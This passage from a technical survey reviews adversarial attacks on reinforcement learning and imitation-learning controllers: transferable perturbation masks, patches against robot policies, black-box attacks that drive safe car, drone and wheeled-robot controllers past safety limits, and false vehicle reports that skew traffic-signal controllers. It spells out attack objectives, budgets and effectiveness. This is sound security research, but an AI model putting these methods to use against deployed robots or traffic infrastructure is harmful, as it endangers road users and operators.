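This rule is too weak for its purpose. It takes the maximum, so only the independent agent that agrees least with the victim affects the score. Suppose a mask changes the victim's action on 90% of screens, and the five agents agree with the victim on 10%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of them. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, so the mask passes, although four of the five agents usually respond as the victim does. Using the minimum instead would require all five to respond differently from the victim.

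Tekgul and Asokan tested the method in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man on six victims and thirty independent agents, trained by A2C, DQN and PPO. They added each of ten masks to the suspect's observations for 40 steps in a separate episode. A mask counted as evidence of theft if the suspect and the victim chose the same action on at least half of those steps, and they judged the suspect to be stolen if more than half of the masks counted as evidence.

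The method identified unmodified copies of all six victims and produced no false positives in 90 comparisons with independent agents, fifteen per victim. But thirty of those comparisons involved agents already used to select the masks, and the other sixty involved agents trained with a different algorithm from the victim's. The evaluation did not include the hardest case, a new agent trained with the victim's own algorithm.

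A thief might alter the copy to hide its origin. Tekgul and Asokan retrained copies for up to 200 episodes, sometimes after deleting 25% to 90% of the network's connections. The masks identified 26 of these 42 altered copies, including all 21 that still played reasonably well (an impact below 0.4 on a scale like Korkmaz's). Retraining a copy to resist perturbations hid its origin better. In Pong, this reduced agreement with the original to 4% without lowering the copy's score. Tekgul and Asokan also tried to make copies by imitation, using the extraction method of Chen and colleagues, but couldn't get good ones. So it's unknown whether imitating a policy also reproduces its response to these masks.

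### What the masks show about separate training runs

FLARE's masks show that agents with the same game, algorithm and network design can have different weaknesses. Suitable masks weren't very rare, as finding ten took between 10 and 110 candidates, but this is less impressive because the selection rule was lenient.

Tekgul and Asokan also ran a test that is more informative for an attacker, because it left out both the penalty and the selection. To find out whether a dishonest accuser could claim someone else's agent, they computed ordinary masks on one independent agent and measured how often the victim responded with the same action. With ε = 0.05, the agreement in Pong was 45% for A2C, 37% for DQN and 56% for PPO. In Ms. Pac-Man it was 0%, 23% and 19%. The agents had four actions, so random choices would agree 25% of the time.

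Individual masks differed widely around these averages. For the A2C agents in Pong, with ε raised to 0.2, agreement averaged 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.49. That is the largest standard deviation possible for values between 0 and 1 with that average, so nearly all the values must be close to 0 or 1. Four of the ten masks made the victim copy the other agent's response almost every time, and the other six almost never did.

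Transfer also depends on how far a mask pushes the victim past the point where its action changes. When Tekgul and Asokan replaced their FLARE masks with ones from the DeepFool-based search, which stops as soon as the action changes, even slightly retrained copies often responded differently from the original. In Pong, they took screens where the original DQN agent and a retrained copy chose the same action without a mask, and where the mask fooled the original. The copy made the same mistake 92% of the time with the FLARE masks but only 12% of the time with the DeepFool-based ones. If such a small change in the weights can undo a minimal perturbation, an attacker working from a surrogate should probably use the whole perturbation budget.

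### Robot policies trained from demonstrations

Kalra and colleagues tested fixed perturbations on robot arms trained on human demonstrations, comparing five training methods. Plain behaviour cloning predicts the demonstrator's action directly, and LSTM-GMM adds memory and allows for several plausible actions. Implicit behaviour cloning scores candidate actions and picks the best. A diffusion policy starts from a random action and refines it in steps. VQ-BET is a transformer that chooses from a learned set of action codes.

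These policies are trained without rewards, but each is still a network that turns images into actions, so the attack works on it in the same way. All five kinds of policy learn from the same demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning agents gather their own experience. The five also share a design for the network that processes the images. These similarities should make transfer easier, so good transfer between the policies is weak evidence that a perturbation will transfer between reinforcement learning agents, while poor transfer is stronger evidence that it won't.

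The table shows how often a diffusion policy succeeded at two tasks. In Can, a robot arm moves a soda can into a bin, and in Square, it fits a square nut onto a rod.

| Perturbation | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|
| random noise | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| from plain behaviour cloning | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| from a separately trained diffusion policy | 0.00 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the attacker doesn't use the victim's weights. It knows the victim's algorithm and network design and trains its own version, and the resulting perturbation makes the victim fail nearly every time. How well a perturbation from plain behaviour cloning works depends on the task. In Can, it lowered the success rate, relative to noise, by 69% as much as a perturbation from another diffusion policy did. In Square, the figure was only 4%, a drop of three percentage points that could be due to chance.

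Transfer can also work well in one direction and poorly in the other. An earlier version of the paper reports success rates for Lift, an easy task in which the arm picks up a cube.

| Source of the perturbation | Plain cloning | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion policy | VQ-BET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| plain cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
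| diffusion policy | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| VQ-BET | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A perturbation from plain cloning made LSTM-GMM fail every time, but one from LSTM-GMM had almost no effect on plain cloning. Gradient similarity alone can't explain this difference, because it is the same whichever model is the victim. The victim's sensitivity must matter too, as Demontis and colleagues found for classifiers. LSTM-GMM was easy to disrupt from any source and was the only one of the four that noise clearly affected. The diffusion policy failed only under its own perturbation. Kalra and colleagues suggest that randomness in how it selects actions protects it, though this didn't help in that case.

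The tables omit implicit behaviour cloning because it almost never succeeded at the Can or Square tasks, even without an attack. A success rate of zero under a transferred perturbation would therefore not be evidence that the attack transferred.

The earlier version also includes a test across tasks, similar to Korkmaz's test across games. Kalra and colleagues computed perturbations on Lift policies and applied them to policies trained with the same algorithm for other tasks. In Can, this lowered the success rate by 40–50% for plain cloning, LSTM-GMM and the diffusion policy, and not at all for VQ-BET. In Square, the reduction was 39% for LSTM-GMM and 11% or less for the diffusion policy and VQ-BET, while the success rate of plain cloning rose. Perturbations computed for the target task reduced success by 100% in all these cases. Less of the damage carried over than between Korkmaz's six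 Atari games, even though the robot tasks have far more in common.

Changing the image network from ResNet-18 to the deeper ResNet-50 also had uneven effects. In Lift, perturbations that had made the diffusion policy and VQ-BET fail completely left their ResNet-50 versions with scores of 1.00 and 0.98, while LSTM-GMM still fell to 0.25. In Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, the change protected the policies much less. The diffusion policy's score fell from 0.78 to 0.54 and VQ-BET's from 0.65 to 0.29.

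### Patches that transfer between newer robot policies

More recent work on robots mostly uses patches, which replace a small part of the scene instead of slightly changing every pixel. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that patches from an older method came to resemble the robot's own gripper, a sign that they had overfitted to one robot and its surroundings. The paper's own method disturbs the network's internal features instead of targeting particular actions.

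Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, also target internal features, just before the network converts them into actions. They optimised a 25-centimetre square patch on a policy called FastWAM and placed it under the object the robot had to handle. FastWAM succeeded 96% of the time without a patch, 62% with a random patch and 33% with the optimised one. For LaWAM, another policy, whose weights the attack didn't use, the rates were 99%, 92% and 37%. Compared with a random patch, the optimised patch lowered LaWAM's success rate by about 56 percentage points and FastWAM's by only 30, because FastWAM already failed so often with a random patch. In the same comparison, LaWAM succeeded 81% of the time with the patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch*.

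### High average transfer and masks specific to one agent

Korkmaz's directions worked on agents trained for other games, while Tekgul and Asokan found masks that distinguish an agent from others trained for the same game. These findings are compatible, partly because Korkmaz measures lost score, while Tekgul and Asokan measure whether agents choose the same actions. If a mask makes one Pong agent always move up and another always move down, both lose nearly every point, so the impact on each is close to 1. But they never choose the same action, so FLARE would classify the mask as specific to the first agent. Tekgul and Asokan don't report how much their masks lower the scores of independent agents, and some may lower them considerably.

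The other reason is that FLARE searches through candidates for unusual perturbations, while an average describes typical ones. If four masks in ten work on a new victim and the other six do nothing, the average transfer is 40%, but an owner can still find plenty of masks that identify a single agent.

An attacker can also try several masks on the same victim. If each mask has an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is 78%. The attacker needs some way to tell which mask is working, such as watching the victim's score, and enough time to try the others before the operator notices.

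## Safe robot controllers attacked from recorded demonstrations

Most of the attacks described so far try to lower the victim's reward. The operator of a robot may care more about whether it stays below a speed limit or inside a boundary. Safe reinforcement learning therefore gives the agent two numbers at each step, a reward and a cost, where the cost is positive if the agent breaks a safety rule. Training looks for the policy π that solves

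maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d,

where V_r is the expected total reward, V_c is the expected total cost and d is the limit on cost.

An attack can lower a safe controller's reward without making it unsafe. For example, a car that stops on an empty track earns nothing but breaks no speed limit. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that standard attacks are not always effective against safe controllers, and proposed two others. Max-cost pushes the victim towards higher cost, and Max-reward towards higher reward. A safe controller often gives up reward to stay within its limit, for instance by driving slowly, so pushing it to earn more can make it break the limit. An operator who monitors only the reward will not notice the problem.

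Both attacks use the victim's critics, the networks that estimate its future reward and cost. An attacker without the victim's weights doesn't have these critics, and may not know the safety rule either. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed inferring the rule from recordings of safe behaviour. The experiments below come from their October 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*.

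### Three models from twenty episodes

The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes in which the victim, called the expert, behaves safely without interference. In four of the five simulated tasks, these episodes total 6,000 steps of observations and actions. The attacker also has an environment that matches the victim's task and returns the task's rewards but not its safety costs. The attacker never queries the victim.

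From this material the attacker trains three models. One is a score ψ that should be high in unsafe states. It comes from inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers a rule from the behaviour of an agent that obeys it. The attacker

1. trains a policy of its own, the learner, to earn as much reward as the expert without a higher total score;
2. adjusts the score so that it is high in states that the learners have visited and low in states from the recordings;
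3. repeats both steps with the new score.

In the second step, the attacker looks for the ψ that maximises

Σ_j [ V_ψ(learner j) − V_ψ(expert) ] − R(ψ),

where V_ψ is the expected total score under a policy, the sum covers all the learners so far, and R penalises large weights to prevent overfitting.

Suppose the reward is for speed and the hidden rule is a speed limit. The first learner drives as fast as it can. The expert never does, so training raises the score at high speeds, and the next learner has to slow down. The method can't distinguish behavior that is forbidden from behavior the expert just happens to avoid. If the recorded car always keeps to the left of its lane for no reason, the score may mark the right side as unsafe.

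The same process produces the second model, a surrogate policy π_s. The third model is a dynamics network f̂ that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Because it learns from the recordings, it may become less accurate as the attack succeeds, like the predictor of Zhao and colleagues.

### An objective that works through the action

The attacker combines the three models to find the perturbation δ that maximises

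ψ( f̂( o, π_s(o + δ) ) ), with no coordinate of δ larger than ε.

The surrogate chooses an action based on the false observation. The dynamics model uses that action and the true observation o to predict a result, which the score rates. The attacker raises the score with 25 steps of projected gradient ascent, each of size 0.05ε, and adds the resulting perturbation δ to the victim's observation.

It matters that δ affects the outcome only through the surrogate's action. A hypothetical car is at position x = 5.8, with a boundary at 6. Its controller steers by a = −0.5(x − 5), and its next position is x + a. Without an attack, the car moves by −0.4 to 5.4. If the attacker shifts the observed position by −0.1, the car moves by only −0.35 and ends up at 5.45, closer to the boundary.

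If the attacker also feeds the false position into the dynamics model, the predicted next position becomes (x + δ) − 0.5(x + δ − 5). This rises with δ, so the attacker chooses +0.1, and the model predicts 5.45. But the car is actually at 5.8. Its controller receives 5.9 and steers back harder, to 5.35, so the attack makes the car safer. The pseudocode in the first version of the paper contains this mistake, although the formula beside it is correct. A theorem in that version has a similar flaw. It shows that the *false* state, paired with the victim's action, would break the safety rule, but the robot is in the true state.

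The real rule gives a cost of 1 on one side of a line and 0 on the other. Like a DQN agent's choice of action, it has no useful gradient, so even an attacker who knew the rule would need a smoother substitute. A score learned by training a network to separate two sets of states usually changes more gradually, and can show the direction of danger before the victim reaches it. This is probably why an attack that looks only one step ahead can work.

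### Cars and drones in simulation

Fan and colleagues attacked controllers for five simulated tasks. One uses the driving simulator MetaDrive, and the other four use simple cars and drones. In those four, an episode lasts at most 300 steps and each step adds at most 1 to the cost, so an episode's cost is the number of steps on which the victim breaks the rule. The table gives the average cost per episode over 50 episodes.

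| Task | Rule | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | stay at or below 10 km/h | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |
| CarCircle | stay inside a side boundary | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | stay in a corridor and below a speed limit | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | stay in a corridor and below a speed limit | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | stay inside a side boundary | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |

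With the largest budget, the CarRun and DroneRun victims broke the rule on about 85% of the steps in a full episode. The effect on MetaDrive was much smaller. Its episodes can last 1,001 steps, so a cost of about 12 means the car drove too fast for just over 1% of a full episode.

The budgets apply to raw sensor values, so an ε of 0.1 might be a large error for one sensor and a small one for another. It also isn't comparable with an ε of 0.1 on images whose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

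The random baselines included uniform noise and noise of exactly ±ε per coordinate. The attack did more harm than all of them in 12 of the 15 conditions (five tasks with three budgets each). In seven conditions, including all three on MetaDrive, it also beat both Max-cost and Max-reward, which use the victim's critics. An attacker with less access can therefore do better with a more suitable objective, as Pan and colleagues had also found.

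The attack often left the task reward almost unchanged. On MetaDrive, the average return was 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 at the three budgets, compared with 256.5 without an attack. In DroneRun, the return was 1,137 without an attack. Under attack, it rose with the budget, from 829 at the smallest to 964 at the largest, while the cost rose from about 9 to 256. An operator who judged safety by the return would therefore have thought the weakest attack the most serious. For these victims, comparisons of damage with and without the weights have to use cost.

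Total cost can also mislead, because an episode that ends early leaves fewer steps in which to break the rule. In DroneCircle, as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of steps that broke the rule rose from 9% to 26%, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The early endings made the total cost fall at the larger budgets. The table shows DroneCircle only up to ε = 0.05, the range over which the total cost rises.

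### How much the learned score contributes

The attack uses three learned models, and any of them could cause it to succeed or fail. To test the score, Fan and colleagues trained three scrambled versions of it, with the labels for expert and learner states randomly shuffled. These have the same network and training schedule as the real score but contain no information about what the expert avoids. For this test, they used the victim's own gradients instead of the surrogate's, so that errors in the surrogate couldn't affect the result.

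The table compares the average costs at ε = 0.10. The black-box results come from 50 episodes and the others from 20 episodes per score.

| Task | Uniform noise | Black-box attack | Scrambled score, victim's gradients | Learned score, victim's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 96.8 | 52.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 58.5 | 49.8 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 43.2 | 14.9 | 68.8 |
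| DroneRun | 128.8 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 267.1 |

The learned score did more harm than the scrambled ones in all four tasks. It added the least in CarRun, where a scrambled score already achieved most of the effect. In DroneRun, the scrambled scores did less harm than noise, so access to the victim's gradients is evidently not enough to make the victim unsafe if the attacker's objective points in an arbitrary direction.

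In DroneRun, the learned score raised the cost to 267 when the attack used the victim's gradients. The black-box attack, which used the surrogate's gradients instead, raised it to only 66, about half as much as noise did. The score and the dynamics model were of the same kind in both cases, so the surrogate is probably the cause. If its gradient often has the wrong sign, the attack may push the drone towards safer actions, as in the example of the car. The black-box attack also did worse than noise at ε = 0.05 in DroneRun and CarRun, but it beat the random baselines in all other conditions.

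Fan and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to train learners at all. They replaced the learned score with three simpler measures of how far a state is from those in the recordings, so that the attack pushed the victim away from the recorded states, and kept the rest of the attack the same. The learned score did more harm than the best of these measures in nine of the 12 car and drone conditions. The exceptions were again the three conditions in which the full attack did less harm than noise. At ε = 0.10, the best simple measure raised the cost to 62.6 in CarCircle, 32.3 in CarRun and 17.8 in DroneCircle. This is more harmful than the uniform noise in the table in both Circle tasks and about equal to it in CarRun. How unusual a state is can therefore partly substitute for how unsafe it is, but comparing the expert with agents that try to earn the same reward gives the attacker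 a better target.

### Recordings of a different controller

In the main experiments, the recordings came from the victim itself. To test another controller's recordings, Fan and colleagues trained all three models on the demonstrations of one controller, the donor, and attacked a second, the target, that had learned the same task independently. They used 11 donor-target pairs across the car and drone tasks, with three budgets per pair, for 33 conditions.

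Across conditions, the median ratio of the cost caused with the donor's demonstrations to the cost caused with the target's own was 1.03. In CarCircle, the two costs differed by no more than 12.5 in any of the 12 conditions. The attacker therefore seems to learn something about the task that isn't specific to one controller, at least when the two controllers operate under the same rules and physics. The study didn't test transfer to a different task or to a robot that moves differently.

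A ratio close to 1 means only that the two attacks did similar harm, and both could have been weak, so the comparison with noise is more informative. The attack beat matched random noise in 25 of the 33 conditions with a donor's demonstrations and in 19 (58%) with the target's own. The latter figure was 75% for the car and drone tasks in the main results, so the controllers used there may have been somewhat easier to attack than others trained for the same tasks.

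Some of the failures were in CarRun, where the controllers broke the rule on only about one step in 2,000 and the attacker couldn't recover a useful score from the targets' own demonstrations. Swapping the demonstrations of two controllers made the attack work on both. At ε = 0.10, the cost rose from 4.9 to 102.4 for one and from 0.0 to 129.8 for the other. An attacker whose first attempt fails can therefore try again with different recordings, but it may not know that the attempt failed because it doesn't see the true costs. For one DroneRun pair, the swap failed in one direction only, so another controller's recordings can also be worse than the target's own.

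The attack also worked on some controllers trained to resist perturbations, even with demonstrations from undefended ones.

### A robot on an indoor track

Fan and colleagues then attacked a small wheeled robot, a ROSMASTER R2, on an indoor track. It had learned to drive with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that penalizes safety violations and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. The training target allowed the robot to exceed its speed limit on 5% of steps.

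An encoder, a separate network with fixed weights, compresses each camera image into 128 numbers, and the controller receives these together with the robot's measured speed and turning rate. The attack changed each of these 130 numbers by up to ε = 0.1 but left the camera image unchanged. To do this, an attacker would have to break into the software between the encoder and the controller, which in this experiment ran on a workstation and not on the robot. An attacker limited to the camera would have to find an image that the encoder turns into the desired numbers, and such an image may not exist.

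Each trial ran for up to 300 steps from a fixed starting point. The cost is the share of those steps on which the robot drove or turned too fast, and every step after it left the track also counts as a violation.

| Attack at ε = 0.1 | Gradients | Left the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| uniform noise | – | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| learned safety score | surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
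| largest change in action | surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| largest change in policy distribution | surrogate | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Max-cost, adapted | victim's cost critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| learned safety score | victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| largest change in action | victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |

Noise did no visible harm in five segments. Those segments alone are too few to show that noise is harmless, since a robot with a 45% chance of leaving the track in each segment would still stay on for all five about once in 20 tries. But the robot also stayed on the track in all nine segments with random perturbations at ε = 0.2. The safety-score attack, using the victim's gradients at the same budget, drove it off the track in nine out of nine segments, after a median of 35 steps.

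When the attacker had the victim's gradients, aiming for unsafe states worked about as well as aiming for the largest change in action, and both attacks drove the robot off the track every time. With the surrogate's gradients, the effect of the attack that only changes actions fell from 83.9% to 34.7%, while the effect of the attack with the safety score fell from 81.9% to 65.2%. The victim's gradients may produce steering errors so large that their direction hardly matters. The surrogate's smaller errors would then do more harm if they all pushed the robot towards danger.

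The smaller loss, the difference between 81.9% and 65.2%, isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24), but the test could easily have missed a real loss because one group had only five segments. The advantage of the safety score over the two other surrogate-based attacks is better supported. Those two attacks drove the robot off the track in 10 of 25 segments combined, compared with 17 of 19 for the safety score (p = 0.001).

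Fan and colleagues pooled the segments from four sessions on two days and did not alternate between attacks within a session, so changes in lighting or battery charge could have affected some attacks more than others. However, the safety score caused a higher mean cost in all four within-session comparisons, which makes this explanation less likely.

The mean cost mostly reflects how soon the robot left the track. Under the surrogate-based attack, it stayed on for a median of 93 steps, and the 207 missing steps alone amount to a cost of 69%. The robot's safety rule covered speed and turning rate. Leaving the track reduced its reward but did not break that rule. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the attack makes the robot lose control, but weaker evidence that the learned score captured the speed rule. The recorded robot also stayed on the track, so the score may reflect that instead.

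### Attacks that train with the victim

Demonstrations can also show what the attacker wants the victim to do. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) attacks simulated robot arms this way. If the victim has learned to close a window, for example, the attacker supplies 20 episodes of an arm opening one. The attacker then trains an adversarial policy, a network that receives the true state s and outputs a false state ŝ, to make the victim behave as in the demonstrations.

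Their method treats the victim as part of the environment. From the attacker's point of view, choosing the false state ŝ leads to the next state s′ with probability

p̂( s′ | s, ŝ ) = Σ_a π( a | ŝ ) · p( s′ | s, a ),

where π is the victim's policy and p describes the real environment. The attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning on p̂ without knowing π. At each training step, it falsifies the state, lets the victim act and observes what happens. As in GAIL, the reward comes from a discriminator, here one that compares the results with the demonstrations.

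The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, but every training step requires the victim to act on an observation the attacker has chosen. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, need only recordings to prepare their attack, and don't use the victim until they carry it out.

| | Fan and colleagues | Yamabe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | safe behaviour, by the victim or another controller | the behaviour the attacker wants |
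| Environment | used to train learners, with task rewards | used with the victim acting in it |
| Victim's role before the attack | at most, source of the recordings | acts on false observations throughout training |
| Computation during the attack | 25 gradient steps per observation | one pass through a network |

Yamabe and colleagues call their attack "black-box" if the attacker sees the victim's actions and "no-box" if it sees only the states. Li and colleagues used "no-box" differently, for an attacker who can't query the target at all. In Yamabe and colleagues' no-box attack, the victim still responds to false observations in every training step, and the attacker learns from where the arm moves next. The state and action determine the next state in these tasks, so the attacker learns nearly as much from the movement as it would from the action.

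Hiding the actions from the attacker protected the victims very little. Across ten tasks, with ε = 0.3 in standardised units, the attack made the arm complete the attacker's task in 58% of episodes when the attacker saw the actions and 55% when it did not. Random noise succeeded in 2%. The attack's success rate ranged from 100% in three tasks to 0% in opening a drawer. Using four demonstrations instead of 20 made little difference, but one was not enough.

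Training with the victim lets the attacker plan ahead. A white-box attack that used PGD to match the desired action at each step succeeded in only 11% of episodes, because it ignored how one action affects the next. The attack by Fan and colleagues also looks only one step ahead, but its goal is easier because there are far more ways to leave a track than to open a window.

Planning requires hours of interaction. Training an adversarial policy with a simulated arm took about six hours on a fast graphics processor. As with *SEBA*, an attacker without a copy of the controller would have to train on the live robot without the operator noticing. The attacker could instead train against an imitation of the victim and rely on transfer, but Yamabe and colleagues always trained against the victim itself.

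Camera images remain difficult for this approach. In a small grid world, Yamabe and colleagues tried to make weak agents score as well as a strong one. When the agent observed its coordinates, the attack raised its score from 0.44 to 0.94. When it observed a picture of the grid, an attack with a budget of three grey levels raised the score only from 0.37 to 0.48, while a white-box attack reached 0.92. With images, the adversarial policy must choose thousands of numbers at each step, which makes learning much harder. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by altering the encoder's 130 output numbers instead of the image, and list attacks on visual inputs as future work.

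## False vehicle reports to a traffic-signal controller

In the robot trial, the attacker could change all 130 numbers that the controller received. Attackers of real systems can usually change only part of the input, and only in certain ways. Traffic signals illustrate how much these limits matter. Some newer controllers rely on radio messages from vehicles, and a vehicle can send false ones.

In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman studied an attacker who can falsify reports from only one of the roads leading into an intersection. The attacker can exaggerate the queue on that road but can't hide vehicles.

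### Four known inputs and two that can change

The victim controls the traffic lights in a simulation of a real four-way intersection in Cologne. Every ten seconds it chooses one of eight phases, which are sets of green lights that don't let conflicting traffic through. It observes the queue length and the front vehicle's waiting time in each of eight incoming lanes, for a total of 16 numbers. Saleh and colleagues trained it with PPO to reduce both. Without an attack, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable.

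The attacker knows the four numbers for its own road and which phase the controller chose. Signal lights are public, but the experiment gives the attacker the exact phase, so it doesn't have to infer the phase from the lights visible on its own road.

From two recorded episodes, the attacker trains a surrogate π̂ to predict the phase. The surrogate has 16 inputs like the victim, but a mask m sets the 12 unknown ones to zero:

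o_K = m ⊙ o,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and m is 1 for the four known numbers and 0 for the rest. This surrogate chose the same phase as the victim 79% of the time. One trained on all 16 numbers did so 99% of the time.

The attacker then uses PGD to find a perturbation δ that pushes the surrogate away from the phase it would choose on the honest report. The search starts from δ = 0 and takes ten steps. After each step, a stricter projection than usual removes any change to inputs other than the attacker's two queue lengths, sets negative changes to zero, and caps each remaining change at ε. The controller receives queue lengths divided by 40, so ε = 0.25 allows 10 false vehicles in each lane, or 20 on the whole road.

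The table gives average waiting times in seconds over eight simulated runs. The last two columns show the results with ten false vehicles per lane and cover only vehicles in the eight controlled lanes, so they don't average to the overall figure.

| Attack | Ten per lane | Twenty per lane | Attacker's road | Other roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| surrogate, one road observed | 15.4 | 27.2 | 1.7 | 14.8 |
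| surrogate, all roads observed | 16.7 | 26.7 | – | – |
| always report the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 | 2.1 | 18.3 |
| random inflation | 9.8 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 |

Observing the other roads made little difference, and neither did having a surrogate at all.

### Why the direction is enough

An attacker normally uses a surrogate's gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each input. Here the attacker can only raise two of the inputs. A controller designed to clear queues should give a road more green time when its queue is longer, so the attacker can guess the right direction without a surrogate.

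The surrogate-based attack behaves much like the simple rule. Each step changes a reported queue by 1.5 vehicles, so seven steps in the same direction reach the cap of ten. If the gradient points down, the projection keeps the change at zero. The attack therefore mostly adds either ten false vehicles or none to each lane, while the rule always adds ten.

Random inflation did much less harm, probably because it reported fewer false vehicles rather than because it lacked a model. The paper doesn't specify the distribution, but if the attack draws each number uniformly between zero and the maximum, it reports half the maximum on average. With a maximum of twenty, that would be ten false vehicles per lane. The wait in that case was 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds caused by always reporting ten. These figures suggest that the number of false vehicles matters more than the method of choosing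 them.

Access to the victim's weights didn't help much either. In a separate comparison over ten runs, the surrogate-based attack raised the average wait from 5.2 to 16.4 seconds, and a white-box attack under the same restrictions raised it to 17.0. A white-box attack that could raise or lower any of the 16 inputs raised it to 56.4 seconds, worse than the fixed timetable. It could hide real queues on busy roads, which false vehicle reports cannot do. The surrogate-based attack caused 95% of the restricted white-box attack's increase in average wait but only 22% of the unrestricted one's, so most of the gap between the black-box attack and the unrestricted one comes from the limits on what false reports can change rather than from lack of access to the weights.

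The surrogate still gives the attacker some control over timing and purpose. It altered 77% of the reports, whereas the rule altered all of them. An attacker who wants a faster trip can also change the objective to

J(δ) = log Σ_{a ∈ A_own} π̂( a | o_K + δ ),

where A_own is the set of phases that serve its own road. The paper doesn't compare waiting times under the two objectives, so the practical value of this choice is unclear.

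Altering fewer reports may make the attack easier to notice. Vehicles in a lane usually pass about two seconds apart, so only about five can join a queue in ten seconds. A surrogate that switches between zero and ten false vehicles would repeatedly produce impossible jumps in the reported queue, while the simple rule would produce only one, at the start. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking how fast reported queues grow, but haven't tested this.

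### Who bears the delay

Other drivers bore almost all of the delay. With ten false vehicles per lane, the surrogate-based attack shortened the average wait on the attacker's road by half a second and lengthened it on the other roads by more than eleven seconds. The attacker's road had a green light 66% of the time, up from 46%. The controller changed phase less often, so the delay came from long green lights for the attacker's road, not from extra time on yellow.

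A selfish driver has little reason to mount this attack when traffic already flows well. Random inflation gave the attacker's road the shortest wait, 1.1 seconds, and did less harm to everyone else. Even with twenty false vehicles per lane, the attacked controller had a shorter average wait than the old fixed timetable, so an operator who compared only those two would conclude that the controller was working.

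All of these results come from one simulated intersection, and most come from one trained controller. When Saleh and colleagues repeated the one-road surrogate attack on five separately trained controllers, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, with each controller's result between 10.0 and 13.3 seconds, so the controller in the main experiments was unusually vulnerable. They didn't test the maximum rule or the white-box attack on the five controllers, so the conclusion that using a surrogate or knowing the weights adds little is based on one controller. The attack also worked when traffic was 20% heavier, raising the average wait from 8.3 to 17.4 seconds, and when it was 20% lighter, raising the wait from 2.9 to 10.8 seconds.

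### Earlier attacks with false reports

Drivers can gain more by cooperating. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) simulated 493 vehicles in Monaco, where reinforcement learning agents controlled 30 intersections. Thirty of the vehicles colluded, and each could pretend to be up to ten vehicles. The attackers knew nothing about the controllers' policies and learned what to report by trial and error.

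When the colluders reported honestly, they waited 15.3 seconds on average. Their wait fell to 1.95 seconds when they always claimed to be ten vehicles, 3.1 seconds when they claimed a random number from zero to ten, and 1.15 seconds when they used the learned strategy. The average wait for other drivers rose from 25.3 seconds to 37.6 when the colluders always claimed ten, and to 40.9 when they used the learned strategy.

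Learning helped here because colluders can interfere with each other. If two of them approach the same intersection on crossing roads and both claim to be ten vehicles, their claims cancel out. But learning improved on the simple rule by only 0.8 seconds, and it took about 3,000 training episodes. Qu and colleagues estimate that even 1,000 episodes could take at least a year on real roads. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) describes a similar attack, known as a Sybil attack, on a learned controller of three intersections. The attacker joins the network under many false identities.

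False reports also work against controllers that don't use reinforcement learning. I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation and tested at real intersections in Arizona and California, calculates its signal plan from the expected arrival time of each vehicle. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) trained decision trees to predict I-SIG's plans from 30 hours of simulated traffic. The trees were so accurate that using them to control the lights increased total delay by only 1.5%. Using the trees to place one false vehicle per plan increased delay by 19%, and placing up to ten increased it by 23%. The researchers didn't test a simple rule, such as always reporting the maximum, so the attack may not have needed such accurate predictions.

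### Getting a false report accepted

To falsify a deployed agent's observations, an attacker must read enough of the channel to plan the attack and must write to it before the agent acts. The false data must also pass authentication and plausibility checks, and change enough of the input to affect the agent's decision. Most experiments assume the attacker can write to the channel.

With connected vehicles, an attacker can easily read the controller's inputs and compute an attack in time. The vehicles broadcast their position and speed to everyone nearby, typically ten times a second, and the intersection broadcasts the state of its lights. The Cologne controller decides only every ten seconds, which leaves plenty of time for a few gradient steps on a small network.

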